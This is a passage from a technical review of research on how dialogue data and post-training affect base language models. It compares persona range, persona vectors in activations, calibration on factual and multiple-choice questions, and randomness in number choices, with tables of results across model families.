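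In the trip-planning conversations, where each traveller had a private list of preferences, post-trained models also revealed more preferences per turn than people did. A judge model found an average of 0.9 preferences in each human turn, 0.9 to 1.2 in each base model turn and 2.8 to 6.6 in each post-trained model turn. When the other speaker only asked how the traveller was, the human and the base model both replied with a pleasantry, while the post-trained model immediately asked for outdoor seating. Part of the gap may come from the judge, because post-trained models repeated the list's wording while base models paraphrased it, and paraphrases are harder to spot.

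The base models did not score higher on every measure. On the booking conversations, Qwen2.5 14B's MAUVE score rose from 0.71 before post-training to 0.75 after it. But the Vendi score for its eight turns fell from 4.9 to 2.6, so the turns were less varied despite the higher MAUVE score.

Some of the base models' varied output was also poor. In one WildChat conversation, a chatbot said it was an OpenAI model, and the real user asked which version it was. For that user turn, the Mistral base model generated "How can we make you the me?" Its post-trained version generated a duller but sensible question about what the chatbot could do. Kang and colleagues accept that base models sometimes produce turns that do not belong in the conversation, and propose letting a post-trained model choose among a base model's attempts.

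All of these differences come from post-training. The Qwen3 base models wrote varied and plausible Reddit comments even though their pretraining data included model-written questions and instructions.

### How the base models compare with one another

The same experiments also allow a comparison between families that probably saw different amounts of dialogue data. The full results cover six of the seven base models. These are their MAUVE scores:

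| Base model | Reddit | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | Bookings | Trip planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

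All six models scored within about 0.01 of one another on Reddit, and their Vendi scores there were also close, from 6.2 to 6.5. If dialogue data greatly reduced the range of forum users that a model can imitate, the Qwen3 models should have scored lower than the others.

The biggest difference between families suggests that dialogue data can add a persona. Llama matched the others on Reddit but was clearly worse at writing chatbot users' messages. Qwen2.5 7B is slightly smaller than Llama but scored 0.96 and 0.95 on the two chatbot collections, so size does not explain the gap. Llama also predicted Reddit comments better than Qwen2.5 7B did (perplexity 13.2 against 14.7, where lower is better) but predicted chatbot users' messages worse (4.3 against 4.1 on WildChat and 4.0 against 3.6 on LMSYS-Chat). Perplexities are hard to compare across families because the models split text into tokens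 differently, but that would not readily explain why the order reversed.

The Qwen models may have trained on more chats and so learned more about how people write to chatbots, which older web text rarely showed. Or they may have trained on these same collections, which are public. Alibaba has not published enough detail to tell. Either way, training on chats would have taught the models to imitate a kind of human speaker, the chatbot user, as well as an assistant.

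One result hints at narrowing. On the trip-planning collection, all four Qwen models predicted their own turns better than people's. For Qwen3 8B, perplexity was 8.4 on its own turns and 12.9 on people's. Llama and Mistral predicted people's turns better, as every base model did on the other four collections, which means that their writing was more erratic than people's. The prompts labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, which might have brought out a more uniform style in models that had trained on dialogue data, but the chatbot collections used the same labels without producing this pattern. The measure also used only one continuation of each of the 306 trip-planning prompts, so a few long and repetitive answers could have produced the result.

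The similarity between the base models is reassuring about ordinary human voices, but it cannot show that dialogue data has no effect. None of the six is known to have trained without it, so there is no control. MAUVE scores of 0.95 or more are also close to the maximum, where differences between models become hard to detect. The prompts also included at least one earlier turn from each speaker, and often more. On the mixture account, dialogue data should have little effect when the context already reveals so much about the speaker. A prompt with almost no information about the speaker would be a harder test.

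The researchers may also have made the models look more alike by removing exact duplicates among the eight continuations before measuring variety. If a model wrote the same turn five times and three unrelated ones, the Vendi score would be about 2.9 for all eight, but 4 after the duplicates were removed. A base model that often repeated the same reply word for word would therefore look more varied than it was.

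Kang and colleagues point out that base and post-trained models both struggle to leave out knowledge a character would lack, so they are poor at portraying people who know little about a subject. Base models make many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do. Dialogue data need not be the cause, because a model trained on Wikipedia and many books has trouble leaving out knowledge anyway.

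### Characters in the activations

If a model does not play a character, its output alone cannot show whether the character is gone or only harder to bring out. Researchers have therefore looked for personas in models' activations.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models play each of 275 characters while answering the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each character and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant was close to the reviewers and consultants. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average for the characters.

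For one of the three models, Gemma 2 27B, they could make the same measurements in the base version. They gave it text the post-trained version had written and found nearly identical directions. The base model therefore already distinguished between these characters when it read text written as them. This does not prove it could write them equally well, since it had written none of the text.

The researchers then steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis, using the direction they had found in the post-trained models. The models completed openings that left the speaker unspecified, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants, and more who called themselves friendly or kind. In both models, fewer speakers described a religious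 or spiritual purpose. Llama's speakers were also less likely to call themselves creative or curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training builds the assistant mainly out of helpful human characters that the base model already has, and adds the idea of being an AI later. Steering these base models mostly brought out people rather than chatbots, which suggests that dialogue data had not already made an AI assistant their main helpful character. This is only modest evidence, because "My job is to" already suggests a human worker.

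The experiment also shows how a base model could become more like an assistant without mentioning AI. Dialogue data might move a model along the same axis, so that it produces more consultants and fewer people with a religious calling. A search for chatbot phrases would not detect this change.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed similar directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They call these directions persona vectors, although the four they studied (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) represent traits that many characters could share. To find the vector for evil, for example, they gave the model descriptions of a man called Alex as either malicious or harmless and had it write what he would do in various situations. They kept the coherent answers that fitted the description, then subtracted the average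 activations for the harmless Alex from those for the malicious one.

Vectors that could steer the model appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining (roughly 13 billion tokens). The evil trait appeared early, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked in the finished chat model, though those from later checkpoints, including some from mid-training, tended to work better. The model also generally became better at expressing the traits when prompted. In post-training, SFT weakened only the impolite trait, while the evil and sycophantic traits weakened during preference optimisation.

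Most of Olmo 3's dialogue data arrived in mid-training, so a severe loss of these traits at that point should have been visible. No such loss appeared, but a small one could have gone unnoticed because the researchers sampled late checkpoints sparsely and, in one comparison, grouped everything after 5 trillion tokens, including the last part of ordinary pretraining. Steering also changes the activations directly, so a steering vector could keep working even if ordinary prompts brought the trait out less often.

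Moskvoretskii and colleagues found similar evil vectors whether they used descriptions, stories or dialogue between characters. Each vector raised the model's evil score by an average of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale when they tested it across all three styles. They got broadly similar results when they repeated the main analysis on Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on its chat version.

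### How much a described persona changes the answers

Describing a person in the prompt should change a model's answers if the model can play that person. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured this in seven base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in their post-trained versions. Each prompt described a person and ended with a choice between answers A and B. The researchers varied one attribute at a time, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and covered 57 attributes. The persona effect is the resulting change in the log odds of A:

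effect = ln[p₁(A)/p₁(B)] − ln[p₂(A)/p₂(B)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities with the two versions of the description. If a bold person chooses A 60% of the time and a cautious one 40% of the time, the effect is about 0.81.

After post-training, the average effect of a persona was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, so models did not generally become less sensitive to personas. In Olmo 3, SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effects of gender shrank in all three tasks. Training a model to imitate an assistant's answers therefore does not in itself stop personas from affecting its output.

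SFT also changed the effects much less evenly than preference optimisation did. The researchers tried to predict each change by multiplying every effect by the same number. For SFT, the error was still 63% to 97% as large as the error from assuming no change, compared with only 22% to 31% for preference optimisation. If dialogue data in pretraining acts like SFT, it could weaken some personas and strengthen others, and an average over many personas would hide both changes.

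A larger effect does not mean a wider persona range. In the example, multiplying the log odds by 4.96 would make the bold person choose A 88% of the time and the cautious one 12% of the time. The two characters would differ more, but each would usually give the same answer, like a stereotype.

Comparisons with US opinion surveys show the same problem. In six of eight, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas was worse at predicting people's answers, and that version was always post-trained. Adjusting each model's temperature to fit human answers removed nearly all of the difference, so the post-trained models' main fault was too much confidence in one answer for each kind of person.

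The base models already had weaknesses before post-training. When Zhou and colleagues changed one trait in a long personal profile, the answers shifted only 2% to 10% as much as when the prompt mentioned that trait alone. Base models also got the direction of real differences between survey groups right only 54% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 95% agreement between two halves of the human sample. Adjusting the temperature could not correct these errors in direction. Post-training significantly changed how often models got the direction right only in Llama 3.1, where it helped.

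## Are these base models still calibrated?

Recent base models are still well calibrated on short factual questions. In most tests, the probabilities they give match how often they are right to within a few percentage points. This includes Qwen3, whose pretraining data is known to have contained model-written questions and instructions. After post-training, the same models are often overconfident by tens of points. Dialogue data in pretraining has therefore not severely damaged calibration on this kind of question. The published tests could miss a smaller effect, because they compare base models with post-trained ones or with each other, and none compares two base models that differ only in their dialogue data.

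### Why next-token training produces calibration

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that a model minimises it by predicting the true frequencies. A base model should therefore be calibrated about the next token. It is less obvious why it should also be calibrated about a whole answer, which it could phrase in many ways.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. They group a model's possible answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most likely group. Suppose that on questions where this confidence is 70%, the answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every answer in the favoured group by about 0.64 and rescaling, which brings the group down to 60%. The average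 saving per question would be:

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 nats

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that pretraining removes any error the network could easily learn to correct, since correcting it would lower the loss.

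Some corrections are harder to learn than others because the model generates one token at a time. To make every Paris-type answer less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before the wording is settled. This is easy to learn only if the network can estimate from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed, though it doesn't need to identify the correct one.

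This account gives no special reason to expect dialogue data in pretraining to harm calibration, because the model still trains on the same loss and a question followed by an answer is just more text to predict. The account does not apply to preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, because their objectives do not reward matching the frequencies in the data.

### Short answers and worked solutions

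Nakkiran and colleagues tested the account in more than 650 experiments on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two mathematics sets and two trivia sets. For each question, they showed the model five worked examples, drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. They treated the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group was right. They measured the difference with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

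Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as much larger ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between base models. They tested models including Mistral 7B, released in 2023, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. These models probably trained on very different amounts of dialogue data, so if such data seriously harmed calibration, some of them should have been noticeably worse calibrated than the others.

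Base models lost their calibration and became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a question reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. If this happens on every question, accuracy is 100%, which is 40 points above confidence. The theory predicts some miscalibration here, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

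To check this explanation, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on was trained to predict the distribution of the model's final answers directly from a school maths problem. Where the add-on did this well, the model was usually well calibrated. The add-ons did worst when the model reasoned step by step, and those were also the cases with large calibration errors.

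Dialogue data could affect calibration indirectly through this exception. Much of it consists of worked solutions, and a base model trained on many of them may start reasoning without being asked. Nakkiran and colleagues noticed that some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when the examples showed one-word answers. They discarded overlong replies to the maths questions, which was reasonable for testing the theory. But those replies would count in ordinary use, and a base model that reasons unprompted could be underconfident on problems where a direct answer would have been well calibrated.

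### Calibration relative to the training mix

Strictly, the theory covers calibration only on text like the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a large and varied corpus makes a model behave roughly as if it had trained on each common type of question. They expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. If most web pages repeat a myth, a model that matches those pages will be confident in a wrong answer.

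Dialogue data can cause the same problem when a chat model writes the answers. Suppose the chat model gets 20% of some type of question wrong, and gives the same wrong answer each time one of those questions is repeated. A base model that imitated it exactly would be almost certain of every answer but right only 80% of the time. It would be calibrated against its training data but overconfident by about 20 percentage points against the facts.

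A model can also be calibrated on a mixture without being calibrated on each part of it. Suppose half the questions come from dialogue data, where the likeliest answer is right 90% of the time, and half come from forums, where it is right 50% of the time. A model that cannot tell them apart can assign 70% to the likeliest answer every time and have an ECE of zero overall, while being 20 points underconfident on the dialogue questions and 20 points overconfident on the forum questions. Nakkiran and colleagues say that calibration on each part requires the model to recognise which part a question belongs to. Olmo 3's chat data has no special markers, which might make that harder, although a question's wording often reveals its source.

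A model that perfectly matches a narrow set of answers is well calibrated, so low calibration error is not evidence that a base model still writes varied metaphors or plays a wide range of characters.

### Does supervised fine-tuning damage calibration?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, so on this theory it should harm calibration less than preference optimisation does. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The third was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

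Other researchers have found that SFT alone clearly harms calibration. In 2023, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* reported fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on two instruction sets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant, cut to the same size. An OpenAI model had expanded Alpaca from 175 example tasks, while volunteers had written OpenAssistant. Alpaca did more damage, and in almost every run the damage grew over three passes through the data. After one pass on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated than the original on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but further passes reversed the gain. Reinforcement learning on the Alpaca-tuned model made little further difference.

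The 2023 researchers blamed the uniformity of Alpaca's answers. They said this was mostly intuition, although a plot of the answers' embeddings showed Alpaca's bunched together and OpenAssistant's more evenly spread. They also found that training a small set of added weights, instead of the whole network, harmed calibration much less. Because longer training on large and varied pretraining data had improved calibration, they expected larger and more varied instruction sets to help too.

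Fine-tuning on newer, larger instruction sets can still harm calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that SFT on Tülu 3 data made several models less calibrated on MMLU. They suggest this happens because MMLU differs from the tuning data and because fine-tuning makes a network's internal representations less varied, which loosens a mathematical limit on its error on unfamiliar questions. Label smoothing reduced the problem. It gives a little of the target probability to every token in the vocabulary instead of all of it to the token in the training answer, so the model is not trained to be completely certain.

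A follow-up shows how much the harm depends on the model. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three base models on OpenHermes or Tülu 3 and tested them on two multiple-choice benchmarks, in 29 and 42 languages. These are the ECE values without label smoothing:

| Model | Benchmark | Base model | After OpenHermes | After Tülu 3 |
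|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Mistral 7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

Fine-tuning on OpenHermes raised Gemma's calibration error on GlobalMMLU sixfold, while Mistral's error on MMLU-ProX fell slightly after fine-tuning on either dataset. The choice of dataset mattered a lot for Gemma but hardly at all for Llama. The Mistral and Llama base models were noticeably miscalibrated on MMLU-ProX before fine-tuning, perhaps because hard questions in many languages are less like most of their training data.

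These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the theory is about error on new text. When a model trains on a small dataset many times, its loss on the training answers keeps falling while its loss on new ones can rise, as happened when Kopiczko and colleagues repeated worked solutions 32 times. Once the loss on new answers starts to rise, training no longer pushes the model towards calibration on new questions. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same reason why many image classifiers are overconfident, since developers often keep training them for accuracy after the loss on new images has started to rise.

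The breadth of the data matters because SFT can calibrate a model only on the kinds of question in the training data. Training on chats does not teach a model to stay calibrated when it has to pick a letter from A to D. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled whole answers and grouped them by meaning, whereas the studies that found harm on MMLU and similar benchmarks compared the probabilities of the listed options. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second. The evidence that SFT is fairly harmless also comes mainly from one family of Mistral models, so a safer conclusion is that SFT can harm calibration, by an amount that varies widely.

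Dialogue data in pretraining avoids most of the conditions that make SFT harmful to calibration. Developers mix it with other text, usually make only one or two passes over it, and often include exam questions like those in the benchmarks. It should therefore harm calibration less than a separate SFT stage does, although none of these studies tested that directly.

### Tuning, chat formatting and stated confidence

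A test of a chat model can mix the effect of its training with the effect of the chat template. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They gave MMLU questions to six base models in a plain format, then to the post-trained versions with and without the template. The confidence came from the probabilities of the answer letters. They also asked the base models to state a percentage for each of the four possible answers. The table gives the ECE in each case:

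| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain format | Post-trained, chat template | Base model, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Post-training added 13.1 points of error on average, and the template added another 2.7. Most of the added error therefore comes from changes to the model's weights and remains when the prompt doesn't look like a chat. But each company's post-training combines SFT with other methods, so these figures don't show how much of the error comes from SFT.

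The last column shows that a base model can have well-calibrated probabilities even when the percentages it writes are inaccurate. The Gemma 3 27B base model had an error of 0.10 by its letter probabilities and 0.52 by its stated percentages. For comparison, a model that always writes 75% would have an error of 0.50, because only one of the four answers to each question is right. A stated percentage is generated text, and a base model may write a number that merely suits the context. Judging base models by their stated percentages would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that they are badly calibrated.

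Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that chat models report more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. They put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was between 16 and 27 points higher in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. A base model trained on many confident assistant answers might develop the same bias. A plain exam question would not reveal it, so it would be worth repeating this test on base models with and without dialogue data.

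### Low error in recent base models

The largest published gaps between base and post-trained models come from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured accuracy and ECE for seven models before and after post-training:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
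|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 11.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |

Accuracy changed by only a few points, so the rise in calibration error came from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to more than 90% after post-training.

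The smallest Gemma model's low calibration error is not informative. Its accuracy of 11.2% is close to chance with ten options, and a model that gave every option about the same probability would also have a low error. The larger models are a better test. Gemma 3 27B was right about half the time, and its ECE of 0.04 means its average confidence was within four percentage points of its accuracy.

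Hu and colleagues recovered much of the lost calibration by blending the weights of the base and post-trained models. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, the post-trained model had a calibration error of 0.320. A blend of 70% post-trained and 30% base weights had an error of 0.065 and answered more questions correctly than either model.

Low calibration error in a base model is evidence about dialogue data only if the model trained on some. If a modest amount of dialogue data were enough to make a model as overconfident as a chat model, a base model trained on it should have a calibration error closer to 0.4 than to 0.04. Multiple-choice questions are a fair test of this because much of the synthetic data in recent base models' training consists of exam questions with answers. On the mixture account, that data should strongly influence how the models answer such questions.

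Qwen3 is the clearest case because it is known to have trained on such data. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the two Qwen3 base models had the lowest errors of the six, at about 0.04. Alibaba has not disclosed how much of this data it used, but the result is strong evidence against the idea that any substantial amount ruins calibration. Qwen2.5 is weaker evidence because less is known about its data, although earlier Qwen models trained on instructions. It is unclear whether the developers of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 added any dialogue data.

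Even the Qwen3 result cannot rule out a small effect from dialogue data. Without that data, the model's calibration error might have been 0.02 or 0.06. Comparing model families can't settle this, because they differ in too many other ways. Training on exam questions could also improve calibration on exams while harming it on questions people ask in conversation.

### Olmo 3 and Marin during pretraining

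Saved checkpoints from a single training run should give a cleaner answer. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, a model from an open development project. They used about 5,000 trivia questions each from TriviaQA and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. For each question, they used a search procedure to find up to ten likely answers and software to group those with the same meaning. They took the probability of the top group as the model's confidence.

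The ECE was about 0.07 for Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA and lower in the other five combinations of model and question set, the lowest being between 0.02 and 0.03. These are averages over several later checkpoints, which for the Olmo models came 40%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the way through the main pretraining stage. The averages show that calibration was good over the second half of that stage, but not whether it was improving or getting worse. In the 2023 tests on Pythia, calibration on ordinary text improved very early and then stayed good, while calibration on factual questions kept improving for longer.

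All of the Olmo checkpoints date from before mid-training, when dialogue data was deliberately added, so researchers could use their results as a baseline for later checkpoints. Marin's results are harder to interpret. Its TriviaQA accuracy rose from 68.4% to 76.1% between checkpoints at 11.1 and 12.4 trillion tokens, which would be consistent with a change to selected data. Wang and colleagues list the checkpoints' token counts and accuracies but not their training data, and the averaged calibration error includes checkpoints from before and after the jump.

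The study also shows that ECE can fail to reflect a change in a model's knowledge. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, the researchers replaced the later checkpoints' confidence with an earlier checkpoint's confidence on the same questions. ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.033, even though the earlier checkpoint had no information about the later answers. Easy questions tend to stay easy during training, so a rough estimate of difficulty is enough for a low ECE.

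Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at just the questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong, and found that the models' confidence loosely followed changes in their knowledge. When they gave equal weight to questions the model had learned and questions it had forgotten, confidence was higher at the checkpoint that answered correctly roughly 63% to 68% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and confidence that followed knowledge perfectly would score 100%.

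The same test would work for comparing Olmo 3 before and after mid-training. If dialogue data made the model sound sure whether or not its answer was right, its confidence would rise on questions it still got wrong. The overall ECE might barely change, because most questions would have the same result at both checkpoints.

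## Can these base models still produce random outputs?

When asked for a random number, most recent base models spread their answers fairly evenly, and far more evenly than the assistants made from them. These base models still choose some numbers more often than others, and a few are strongly biased. No experiment described here compares base models that differ only in dialogue data. However, OLMo 2, whose developers added instruction data late in pretraining, gave the most evenly spread answers of the 16 base models in the broadest comparison.

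A model asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 should give each of the 11 numbers a probability of about 9%. This ability differs from calibration about facts because there is no right answer.

Next-token training does not necessarily teach a model to choose evenly, because people do not choose evenly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* cites four surveys that together asked 1,770 people for a number from 0 to 9, and 28.4% of them chose 7. A model that imitated those people perfectly would be well calibrated as a predictor of human text but a poor random number generator.

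### Llama 3.1 choosing numbers

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One version was Meta's chat model. The other three came from successive stages of Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe, after SFT, after preference optimisation and after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

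West and Potts collected 1,500 valid answers from each model to a request for a random integer from 0 to 10. Both base models' answers were less evenly distributed than a true random number generator's, but the post-trained versions' answers were roughly ten or more times further from uniform by the χ² measure. Meta's chat model answered 7 most of the time. Raising the temperature until the 8B post-trained models had at least as much next-token entropy as the base model did not solve the problem, because much of the redistributed probability went to invalid answers.

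The SFT version was the least biased of the four. It is also the most relevant to dialogue data in pretraining, because the Olmo team included Tülu 3's SFT set in Olmo 3's mid-training. Fine-tuning Llama on that data clearly made its choices less random, but the data was about 1% of the much larger mix used to train Olmo 3's base model.

The base models' most common answer was also 7, though it was much less dominant. The 70B base model's answers were less evenly spread than the 8B base model's.

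West and Potts then asked for ten random numbers in a single answer. The 8B base model had a χ² value of 13.9, compared with 52.3 to 129.1 for its post-trained versions. The 70B base model scored 29.2, worse than the three Tülu versions (18.3 to 22.9) but better than Meta's chat model (43.6). These values exceed 10, the maximum χ² distance for 11 options, so they are probably the usual test statistic, which multiplies the distance by the number of draws. If so, independent uniform draws would average 10, and the 8B base model's 13.9 could easily be due to chance.

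However, a model can produce each number about equally often without its sequences being random. In ten independent draws from 11 numbers, about three are typically repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. Both base models most often produced three repeats, while every post-trained version most often produced none. Avoiding repeats makes the next number easier to guess, but it also makes the overall counts more even, which may explain why the larger Tülu models did better than their base model on χ².

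### Games against an opponent that knows the odds

West and Potts also tested whether the models could be unpredictable when it mattered. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that estimated the probability of each move from the model's next-token probabilities. The program then played whatever beat the likeliest move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the model's likeliest hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost:

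| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, preference optimisation | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

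The base models did best in every column but still lost at rock-paper-scissors. Their most likely move usually had a probability of around 50%, whereas a perfectly random player would give each move 33%. The post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often are, but the base models showed no such consistent pattern. The SFT versions came close to the base models in rock-paper-scissors but fell far behind in hide-and-seek, so the harm from SFT depends on the task.

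### Human habits, model size or dialogue data?

The base models' preference for 7 could come from human writing, since people share it, or from dialogue data or chatbot text on the web, since chat models choose 7 even more often. A larger model might learn either habit better, which would explain why the 70B base model was less even than the 8B one. But the 70B base model was also less predictable in both games, so size does not make a base model less random in general. West and Potts also ran the 70B models at lower numerical precision, so size was not the only difference between the models. Their study cannot separate these causes because they tested only one family of base models and Meta has not disclosed how much dialogue data it used.

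*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* covers more families and measures probabilities without sampling error. For each number, it adds up the probabilities of the usual ways to write it, including the probability that the model stops there. Otherwise, some of the probability of "17" would count towards "1". The prompt for base models gave two worked examples and then asked for a random number from 1 to 30. These are the base models' total variation distances from uniform, where 0 is perfectly even and 0.967 is the maximum:

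| Family | Distance by model size |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7B: 0.063 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.107 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 0.276; 3B: 0.079 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 0.106 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.178; 4B: 0.135 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B: 0.145 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.360; 1.5B: 0.498; 3B: 0.235; 7B: 0.110 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 0.225; 1.7B: 0.445; 4B: 0.196; 8B: 0.475 |

OLMo 2's result is good evidence that a base model can train on instructions and still choose numbers evenly. The base model gave a valid number 99.5% of the time, so its evenness does not come from failing to follow the request. Its post-trained version scored 0.520, and choices also became less even after post-training in the other 14 pairs of models that the paper could compare.

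Qwen3 8B, which also trained on model-written questions and instructions, had the second least even outputs of the base models. Five of the eight Qwen base models produced 17 most often, compared with one of the eight others. Seven of the 15 post-trained models also produced 17 most often, so the Qwen models may have learned it from chatbot answers. But people may favour 17 too, and the human surveys cited in the paper do not cover this range. Model size explains little, because the Qwen3 scores rise and fall as the models get larger.

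Other number habits suggest that chatbot text has had little influence on most base models. When choosing numbers from 1 to 100, the median post-trained model almost never picked multiples of 10, while the median base model picked them 92% as often as it would if every number were equally likely. If base models had learned to choose numbers mainly from chatbots, they should have avoided round numbers too. Base models did choose the first and last numbers in the range only 30% to 60% as often as the average number in between. Ordinary human writing could explain this habit, since psychologists have proposed that people rule out endpoints because they seem too obvious.

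Qwen3 8B looks much better when tested on a shorter range. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that models gave to the digits 0 to 9 as the first token of an answer. The Qwen3 8B base model gave each digit between 5.0% and 13.5%, and the Olmo 3 7B base model between 5.7% and 13.6%. Their total variation distances from uniform work out at about 0.12 and 0.11. Neither favoured 7, which got 10.5% from Qwen3 and 11.7% from Olmo 3, whereas 28.4% of people chose it. The post-trained Qwen3 8B put 97% of its probability on two digits.

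Qwen3 8B's distance was 0.12 in one test and 0.475 in the other, but the tests used different ranges, prompts and methods. A single random-number prompt is therefore a poor measure of how random a base model is. Neither study compared checkpoints from before and after mid-training. That comparison would take little compute with the exact method in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, which needs at most 200 short runs of the model for the numbers from 1 to 100.

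### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

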